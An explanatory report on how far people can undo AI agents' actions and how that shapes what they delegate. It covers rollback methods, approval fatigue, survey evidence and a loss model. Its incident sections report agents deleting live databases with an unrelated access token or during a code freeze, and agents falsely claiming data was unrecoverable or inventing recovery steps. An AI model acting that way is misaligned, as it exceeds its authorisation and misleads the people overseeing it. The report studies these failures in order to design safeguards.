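People can usually undo an AI agent's edits to a file if someone has kept the earlier version. They can only partly make up for a mistaken payment, and they can't take back a secret once somebody has read it. But people are often wrong about what they can undo. In April 2026, the founder of a small software company learned that a single command had apparently deleted a database and its backups, then heard three days later that the data had survived. Such mistakes matter because an undo option makes relying on an agent less risky only if the option works.

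### Four classes of action

The table sorts what a student's agent might do by how far the student could undo it.

| Class | Example | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable from a saved state | The agent edits project notes | Put the saved version back | Nothing, if nobody has used the edited notes |
| Reversible by a second action | It books a study room | Cancel the booking | Another student may have gone elsewhere |
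| Compensable only | It pays for the wrong textbook | Return the book for a refund | Postage, fees and lost time |
| Irreversible | It reveals a password, or a professor reads its email | Limit the harm with a new password or a correction | The reader still knows what they read |

Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. A booking can be reversed until the cancellation deadline, and an email can be stopped until the mail program sends it.

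*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a complete record of that state, the person or agent restoring it must not need anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A copy of the student's sent email meets the first condition, but it doesn't prevent the recipient from reading the email or acting on it.

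Small technical differences can also determine whether an action can be undone. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed browser tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that connect agents to files, databases and online services. They judged that 333 of these change nothing. Of the other 203, they classed 115 (57 per cent) as irreversible and 31 (15 per cent) as restorable. These are draft labels, made with help from AI. Sufi later reviewed a sample that included all 31 restorable tools, again with AI suggestions, and rated only two in the sample as restorable. Part of the disagreement was over whether an outsider might see the change, so even people who study the question can find it hard to say what is reversible.

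In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic judged only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions irreversible. At that rate, an agent would still take about eight irreversible actions in every 1,000.

### How rollback works and where it stops

Developers have five main ways to make an agent's errors recoverable.

| Method | How it works | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The agent's software saves files before changing them | Changes that the software doesn't track |
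| Version history | A program keeps successive versions of a file | Files outside the history and unsaved work |
| Backup | A system copies the data on a schedule | Work since the last copy, and commands that delete the copy too |
| Delayed execution | A system waits before it deletes or sends something | The end of the delay, and any route that skips it |
| Compensating transaction | A second action offsets the first | Fees, and actions with no counterpart |

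Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a checkpoint before acting on each of the user's instructions. According to Anthropic, rewinding to a checkpoint reverses edits the agent made with its file-editing tools, but not changes it made by running shell commands, which can also overwrite or delete files. Rewinding also doesn't reverse most edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts). By default, the software deletes a session's checkpoint files about 30 days after the last checkpoint.

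Many programmers rely instead on Git, a program that records past versions of files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that Git covers only selected files within a project, and people often exclude large or sensitive ones. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

A backup is safer if no single failure can destroy both it and the original. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of a $124 billion Australian fund, even though the fund had copies in more than one region. A backup with another company saved the data, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024).

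Compensating transactions suit tasks with several steps. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the idea to the "saga" pattern, which database researchers described in 1987. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then finds the conference is full, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes an agent system called SagaLLM that plans these compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure. But the hotel may keep a deposit, and an email telling colleagues about the trip has no compensating action.

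Restoring an old version of a file can also erase good work. Waghmare and Sufi tested cases where an agent edits one paragraph of a file and someone else then edits another. Restoring the whole file removed the agent's edit, but it also erased the other person's edit in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file for a person to resolve. An undo button that restores the whole file is less useful for shared work than for private work.

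### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on, on 24 April 2026. The founder, Jeremy Crane, published a detailed account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

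The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The command took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. Several safeguards could have prevented or limited the damage.

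| Safeguard | What it should have done | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules against destructive commands | Made the agent ask first | Nothing enforced the rules |
| An access token created for managing web domains | Kept the agent away from the data | The token also allowed deletions |
| Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions | Left time to cancel | It covered the website's dashboard, but not the API, the interface that programs use |
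| Volume backups | Preserved a second copy | Railway kept them in the same volume as the data |

The backups mattered most, because they should have made the data recoverable whatever the agent did. Crane had evidently counted on them, but found a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. The most recent copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

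Railway's staff already knew that the delay didn't cover the API. Another customer had deleted a volume through the API on 13 April. A Railway employee told that customer, in a support thread called *Postgress volume lost*, that the deletion was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

Railway restored PocketOS's data, as Crane announced on 27 April (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as a data centre failure. Abdelwahab also writes that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable, whereas Crane thought it had destroyed them. Either way, a customer could not use backups they could not see, and Crane went more than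 30 hours without knowing whether Railway could recover anything.

The recovery did not undo everything. The rental firms had still lost a Saturday's normal business and could at best receive compensation for it. They had presumably also taken new bookings in the meantime, which PocketOS would have had to merge with the restored data.

Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, including those made through the API, and also delays the deletion of backups. These delays would have protected PocketOS from the agent's mistake.

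### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, even though he had ordered a code freeze that barred any changes. The agent told Lemkin that rollback could not restore the data, but he tried it and it worked, according to posts reproduced by LatestLY. Replit's rollback covered database changes, according to documentation quoted by The Stack. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the option. Replit afterwards separated test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

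An agent can be a poor source of information about whether its own errors can be undone. Zhong and colleagues examined 207 publicly reported incidents and demonstrated attacks in which agents misused files. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent of cases and gave a false account in 11 per cent. One false account included made-up recovery steps.

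Many deletions are permanent, although people were too pessimistic about recovery in both database incidents. Among Zhong and colleagues' cases with a known outcome, 40 per cent involved some permanent loss, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair and 31 per cent were easy to reverse. People are more likely to report serious losses, so the true share of cases with permanent loss is probably lower.

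### Noticing the error in time

Undo is useful only if someone notices the error while it can still be reversed. In Zhong and colleagues' cases, 83 per cent of users noticed the harm at once, 10 per cent noticed later and 8 per cent remained unaware. The true share who notice must be lower, because users can't report errors they never learn of. The cases in which users remained unaware came from security researchers and typically involved stolen passwords or access keys.

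Crane noticed quickly because the whole service had stopped. A subtler error can go unnoticed until backups made before it have expired. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days, according to its *Backups* page. If an agent changed some customers' phone numbers and nobody noticed for ten days, every remaining daily backup would contain the wrong numbers. A weekly backup from before the error should still exist, but restoring all of it would erase at least ten days of later work.

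Agents can sometimes catch their own errors if they can see what they have changed. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and shows the agent the effects of each command. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the side effects for part of the task, so the user would have had to find them in the final review. YoloFS can't undo the reading of a password, so it asks for permission before the agent opens sensitive files.

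### Approval prompts

Confirmation prompts are the obvious protection against irreversible actions, but repeated prompts can lead to approval fatigue, the inattention that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider this fatigue a core weakness of human oversight.

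Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. A high approval rate is ambiguous by itself, but Anthropic also gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

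The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have paid less attention. But having less to lose does not easily explain the decline within sessions, which approval fatigue predicts.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most permission prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line. Approving "python3 setup.py", an example from Zhong and colleagues, authorises whatever setup.py contains. Users seem to look harder at requests they can understand. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans also give people more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

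Developers responded in 2026 by having agents ask for approval less often. Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model checks actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. The checker blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It did slightly worse on real cases. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

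Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without any check, partly because users can review and undo those edits through version control. That works well for a programmer who saves versions often, but a beginner with no version history has less protection, even though the agent has the same freedom to edit.

Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce the number of approval prompts. In 1,209 recorded agent sessions without attacks, Waghmare and Sufi's system for doing this would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule that asked before any action that changed something. In 29 recorded attacks, their system would have asked for approval of the harmful action every time, while the simpler rule would have asked in 18. But this improvement came entirely from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

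Users can also write their own permission rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review while 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the users' rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and that people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions themselves. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. They recommend that prompts show more clearly whether an action can be undone, and that developers not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

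### When an agent buys the wrong thing

A consumer whose agent makes a bad purchase may get the money back, but usually under the seller's ordinary return or cancellation terms rather than any right specific to agents. Suppose a student's agent spends $120 on the wrong edition of a textbook. If the shop accepts returns, the student recovers $105 after paying $15 for postage, but may still go without the right book for a week.

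If the seller won't take a purchase back, it is less clear whether the buyer can recover the money. *Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as "murky". One difficulty is that the buyer authorised the agent to shop but may never have approved that particular purchase. The company behind the agent might also argue that the agent followed a vague instruction reasonably.

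Financial trades are harder to reverse than purchases from a shop. If an agent buys $1,000 of the wrong shares and they fall by 5 per cent before the user sells them, the sale doesn't recover the $50 loss. Finder, a commercial comparison site, says in its guide *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* that the user bears such losses. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) imagines an agent that is told to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but loses it on an unauthorised bet. Lichtenberg writes that nobody currently has to repay the user, which is too sweeping as a general rule because a company can be liable for its own AI, as Air Canada was for its chatbot. But a user whose personal agent loses money can't count on a refund.

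### Does an undo button make people check less?

None of these studies directly tests whether people check an agent's work less when they know they can undo it, and it is unclear whether anyone has. There is reason to expect that they do, because checking saves less time when mistakes are quick to undo. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2 per cent of its actions, and each mistake wastes 200 minutes of work if nobody can undo it. An average of four minutes is then lost per action, so a one-minute check that catches the mistakes is worthwhile. If the user can always undo a mistake in five minutes, the average loss falls to 0.1 minutes, and the check takes longer than it saves.

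The undo function may work less often than the user thinks. If it fails for half of the mistakes, the user loses about two minutes per action on average and should still check. A user who skips the check is reasoning sensibly from a false belief, much as Crane did in relying on backups stored on the same volume as the data.

People might also check an agent's work more afterwards if they can undo it. The students in Gilbert and Ebert's study seemed to keep looking for faults in a choice while they could still change it, and users might do the same with an agent's work while they can still undo it. An experiment would need to measure checking both before and after each action, since the ability to undo could reduce checking beforehand and increase it afterwards.

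Designers can at least avoid giving users false confidence. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a rollback screen that previews which of an agent's steps it will reverse and marks those it can't. A student would see that the agent can restore the project notes and cancel the study room booking, but can't take back the email to the professor.

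## How do the three factors combine when people decide what to hand over?

The three factors can partly substitute for one another. A person needs less confidence in an email agent if they can undo its mistakes, or if someone else will bear the loss. Simple arithmetic shows how this could work, but there is little direct evidence that people decide this way. Surveys of what people would hand over have mostly measured trust and past use, not who bears the loss from an error or whether anyone can undo it.

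### Which hazards people accept

Researchers studied why people accept some dangers and not others long before AI agents existed. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr used historical statistics, assuming that a society's past decisions reveal which risks it accepts. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. This research is often summarized as showing that people tolerate a hazard less, at the same level of risk, if it is unfamiliar, uncontrollable or irreversible, but the evidence for that is mixed.

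In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 US adults, who considered 30 activities and technologies such as bicycles, surgery and nuclear power. Some participants rated how risky each one was, and others rated its benefits. Everyone then said whether the risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. The acceptable level of risk is the risk rating divided by that number. For example, motor vehicles had a risk rating of 50, and the people who had rated risks wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 6.3.

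Participants also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, which mostly reduced to two dimensions, as in 1978. "Dread" hazards are catastrophic, hard to control and instinctively frightening, while "unknown" hazards are new, poorly understood and slow to take effect. The acceptable level of risk was lower for the more unknown hazards, but people also thought these hazards less risky to begin with. Since the acceptable level is calculated from the risk rating, a hazard with a low rating gets a low acceptable level even if people are content with it as it is. The lower levels therefore don't necessarily show intolerance of the unfamiliar.

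Familiarity also had two opposite effects on how risky a hazard seemed. With the other characteristics held constant, people rated hazards as riskier when they were newer, but also when the people exposed to them understood them well. Similarly, one student may be wary of an agent because it is new, and another because they have learned over months of use that it mixes up files.

The results for control are also hard to interpret. Uncontrollable hazards scored higher on dread, and hazards that scored higher on dread were rated riskier. But when Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight characteristics constant, people rated the more controllable hazards as riskier. With only 30 hazards and nine closely related characteristics, the estimate for any single characteristic is fragile.

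The nine characteristics did not include reversibility. McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic (1995), in *Characterizing Perception of Ecological Risk*, did include it when they asked 68 students at the University of British Columbia to rate 65 threats to nature. Students tended to see irreversible threats as also destructive, long-lasting and likely to wipe out species. This group of characteristics had the strongest link with overall risk, a correlation of 0.58. Ratings of how far people could control or avoid a threat had almost no link with its overall risk.

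Being able to repair damage may therefore matter more to people than being able to control its cause. But nuclear war and the loss of animal species were at the top of the students' list and outdoor recreation was at the bottom, so the harms also differed in size. The study can't show whether people mind an irreversible harm more than a reversible one of the same size.

### A model of expected loss

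A simple formula can illustrate how the three factors might combine, although it is not an established account of how people decide. Suppose a student has won a $5,000 scholarship and asks an agent to upload the document needed to claim it. If the agent uploads the wrong document and the student notices before the deadline, putting it right takes $20 worth of work. Otherwise, the student loses the scholarship. The average loss from handing over the task is

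expected loss = s × p × [d × c + (1 − d) × L].

Here p is the student's estimate of the chance of an error, and d is the chance that the student catches the error and undoes it in time. c is the loss from having to undo the error, L is the loss if it stands, and s is the share of L that the student bears.

If the student thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of an error and a 95 per cent chance of catching it, and would bear the whole loss, the expected loss is

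1 × 0.02 × [0.95 × $20 + 0.05 × $5,000] = $5.38.

If the scholarship website doesn't let anyone replace a document, d is zero and the expected loss is $100. Suppose the agent saves the student $10 worth of time. Handing over the task is worthwhile if the student can replace the document, but not otherwise.

Familiarity mainly affects p, accountability mainly affects s, and recoverability affects d and c. The table shows how changing p or s affects the expected loss.

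| Situation | Student can replace the document | Student can't replace it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of error, student bears the whole loss | $5.38 | $100 |
| 1% chance of error, student bears the whole loss | $2.69 | $50 |
| 2% chance of error, university covers 90% of the loss | $0.54 | $10 |

Because the formula multiplies the factors, each matters most when the others give little protection. The university's promise is worth $90 to a student who can't replace the document, but less than $5 to one who can. If people think this way, an experiment should find that liability greatly affects whether they hand over irreversible actions but has very little effect for actions they can easily undo. Researchers who averaged the results for both kinds of action would miss this difference.

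Being able to undo errors can also reduce expected loss as much as a very large improvement in reliability. If a student can't replace the document, the agent's error rate would have to fall from one in 50 tasks to about one in 930 to bring the expected loss down to $5.38.

Most of that benefit depends on noticing the error. The few errors that the student misses account for $5 of the $5.38 expected loss. Making corrections free would save only the other 38 cents, but raising the chance of catching an error from 95 to 99 per cent would cut the expected loss to $1.40. An agent that clearly reports what it has uploaded may therefore be more useful than one with a faster undo button.

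One factor can affect several parts of the formula. Familiarity can raise d by helping the student catch errors, and accountability can raise it by giving them a reason to check. Accountability may also lower p if the agent's maker is liable.

The formula also shows two ways people might hand over too much. One is by underestimating p. If the document can't be replaced, a student who thinks the agent makes an error once in 1,000 tasks would put the expected loss at $5, when it is really $100. Such a belief could last for some time, since people seem to revise their estimates of an AI's accuracy only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

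The other is a low s, which can lead to the same choice without any mistaken belief. If the university covered 95 per cent of the loss, the student would save $10 worth of time and lose an average of only $5, but the university would lose an average of $95.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only errors, so it can't explain delegation regret, such as when a student objected to a good email they hadn't approved.

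It also leaves out anger. A company can fully compensate a customer and still lose them if they learn that it skipped safety tests to save money. But a student who suffers all the consequences of an honest mistake may not resent anyone for it.

The formula gives the same result for a 2 per cent chance of error whether the student knows the odds or is guessing. Suppose one agent has made errors in 2 per cent of tasks over a long record, while a new agent's error rate is equally likely to be anything from zero to 4 per cent. The expected loss is the same, but many people would choose the agent with known odds, a preference that economists call ambiguity aversion. Familiarity could therefore make people more willing to use an agent even if it didn't change their estimate of how often the agent fails.

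Finally, the formula treats one loss of $5,000 as no worse than 250 losses of $20. A student who needs the scholarship to pay the rent would reasonably consider the single loss worse, so an undo option or a promise of compensation is worth more to that student than the formula implies.

### How reliability compares

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that a robot's performance and other attributes matter a great deal to trust. *Evolving Trust in Robots* expands on an earlier meta-analysis of 29 studies, which yielded about 20 usable sets of results. Across all the factors in those studies, the average correlation with trust was 0.26. In experiments, the average effect on trust was 0.71 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The robot's performance and other attributes contributed most.

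These averages cover many factors together, so 0.71 is not the effect of reliability alone. The earlier meta-analysis also sorted its factors into characteristics of the person, the robot and the environment, with no separate category for accountability or recoverability. Its ranking is good evidence that performance matters more than most of the other factors researchers had studied by then, but it doesn't show that performance matters more than an undo option, because researchers rarely vary whether people can undo errors.

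In the conjoint experiments on hiring and permits, people usually valued greater accuracy more than the chance to appeal. But the researchers offered large improvements in accuracy, and people might well have valued an appeal more than a smaller improvement, such as cutting wrongful rejections from 12 to 10 per cent.

### Forty-five tasks for an agent

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports a survey of 289 US adults, run between April and July 2026, about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do in nine areas of life. Each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area, which gave 2,601 judgements. They rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do, assuming it could do the whole task, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

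People were most willing to hand over travel tasks (an average of 2.40) and communication tasks (2.37), and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support tasks (1.51). For a quarter of the communication tasks, they wanted the AI to do everything. This is consistent with the students wanting an agent to ask before it sent an email, because the survey's email task was only to draft messages, and a person can discard a bad draft.

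The researchers then estimated how closely each of several attitudes was linked to how much work people would hand over, holding the others constant.

| Difference between judgements | Change in desired automation, in points |
|---|---|
| One point more trust in the AI agent | +0.47 |
| One point more desire for the AI to take the lead | +0.20 |
| Has used AI for this task before | +0.16 |
| One point more expected financial saving | +0.07 |
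| One point more worry about a less fulfilling life | −0.08 |
| One point more concern about privacy | No clear link |

Trust has the largest estimate, but some of that may come from how the questions were worded. Asking people whether they trust an agent "to complete this task for you" is much the same as asking how much of the task they want it to do.

The estimate for past use is harder to interpret. If experience makes people hand over more by raising their trust, holding trust constant removes that part of the effect, and 0.16 is too low. But the estimate could also be too high, because people who like handing work to AI are more likely to have tried it already. The question was also only whether someone had used AI for the task, so a person who had tried it once would have given the same answer as a person who knew exactly how it tends to fail.

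Neither accountability nor recoverability appears in the table, because the survey had no questions about who would be responsible for a mistake or whether anyone could undo it. The agents it described were also imaginary, so people's trust couldn't be compared with actual reliability. People who wanted little or no automation could give "the consequences of a mistake would be too serious" as a reason, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

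People's own descriptions of how the AI should work offer a little more evidence about control. In 48 per cent of the usable answers, they asked it to carry out the task or produce the finished work. In only 9 per cent did they explicitly keep the right to review, approve or overrule it. The others may also have wanted a final say, but nobody asked them about it directly. The answers suggest that people don't always think about approval until an agent has surprised them, as the email agent surprised the students.

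### Tasks where errors are serious

Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, asked more directly about the consequences of errors. In March 2025, 923 adults in German-speaking Switzerland rated 17 tasks from 0 to 100 on how objective each task was, what share of it AI should do, and how high the risks would be if there were an error. The table shows the average ratings for four of the tasks.

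| Task | Preferred AI share | Objectivity | Risk if there is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a weather forecast | 62 | 63 | 41 |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 33 | 65 | 72 |
| Delivering a court judgment | 22 | 63 | 71 |
| Composing a song | 33 | 33 | 25 |

People thought forecasts, diagnoses and judgments were about equally objective, but they wanted much less AI in the two where an error would be more serious. But low risk was not enough to make them welcome AI. They saw little danger in a bad song and still wanted people to do most of the composing.

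Across all 17 tasks, the preferred share of AI was 0.7 standard deviations lower when risk was one standard deviation higher and objectivity was the same. It was 0.8 standard deviations higher when objectivity was one standard deviation higher and risk was the same. Together, risk and objectivity accounted for half of the variation between tasks. But there were only 17 tasks, and they differed in other ways. For example, people may prefer AI for weather forecasts because they think AI is good at forecasting, and the survey didn't ask how often they expected AI to make mistakes.

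Risk "in case of errors" is close to the part of the formula in square brackets. It combines the size of the loss with the chance of undoing it, and possibly with who would bear the loss. Michel and Siegrist mention recoverability when they discuss their results, pointing out that anyone can stop listening to a bad song, whereas most people can't tell whether a diagnosis is right. They didn't ask participants about either point, so their results can't show whether people leave diagnosis to doctors because mistakes are serious or because patients may not notice them in time.

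The survey also touched on accountability. Participants rated how much they trusted information from AI companies, how much they trusted the authorities to regulate AI, and how confident they were that the authorities would punish its misuse. People with more of this social trust also trusted AI itself more, and people who trusted AI more wanted it to do more. Once Michel and Siegrist had allowed for trust in AI, social trust had no clear link with the preferred share. This fits the idea that accountability works by making people expect better performance, rather than by promising them compensation. But the survey measured everything at one time, so people who already liked AI may have thought better of its regulators as a result. The questions also concerned misuse in general, not who would pay for a particular mistake.

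A Chinese survey seems to contradict the finding about risk. In *Beyond Risk Reduction*, Ding, Wu and Wang (2026) analysed answers from 6,617 adults about 11 uses of AI, including household robots and autonomous vehicles. People who saw more benefits in AI were much more willing to accept it, but those who saw more risks were also slightly more willing.

The two surveys are compatible because they make different comparisons. Michel and Siegrist compared tasks, and found that people want less AI where errors are more serious. Ding and colleagues compared people, and asked about broad risks such as job losses, invasions of privacy and bias. Someone who follows AI closely may worry about its effects on society, use it every day and still want a human judge. In the Chinese survey, people who knew more about AI saw both more benefits and more risks in it, much as Fox-Glassman and Weber found that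 people gave higher risk ratings to hazards they understand well.

Ding and colleagues suggest another reason: people who expect the government to control AI may feel protected enough to use it despite the risks. That would be an effect of accountability, but they didn't test this explanation. They also left out more than a third of the original 10,294 respondents for answering "do not know" to important questions. Those respondents were probably the least familiar with AI, so we can learn little from the survey about how unfamiliarity affects acceptance.

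The table compares what the three surveys asked about each factor.

| Survey | Reliability | Familiarity | Accountability | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* | Trust in the agent | Past use of AI for the task | Not measured | Not measured |
| Michel and Siegrist | Trust in AI | Not measured | Confidence in regulation and punishment of misuse | Not measured separately from risk |
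| Ding and colleagues | Belief that automated systems are competent | General knowledge of AI | Not measured | Not measured |

None of the surveys in the table measured both who would bear a loss and whether anyone could undo it, so they can't show whether people care less about liability when an action is easy to reverse, as the formula predicts.
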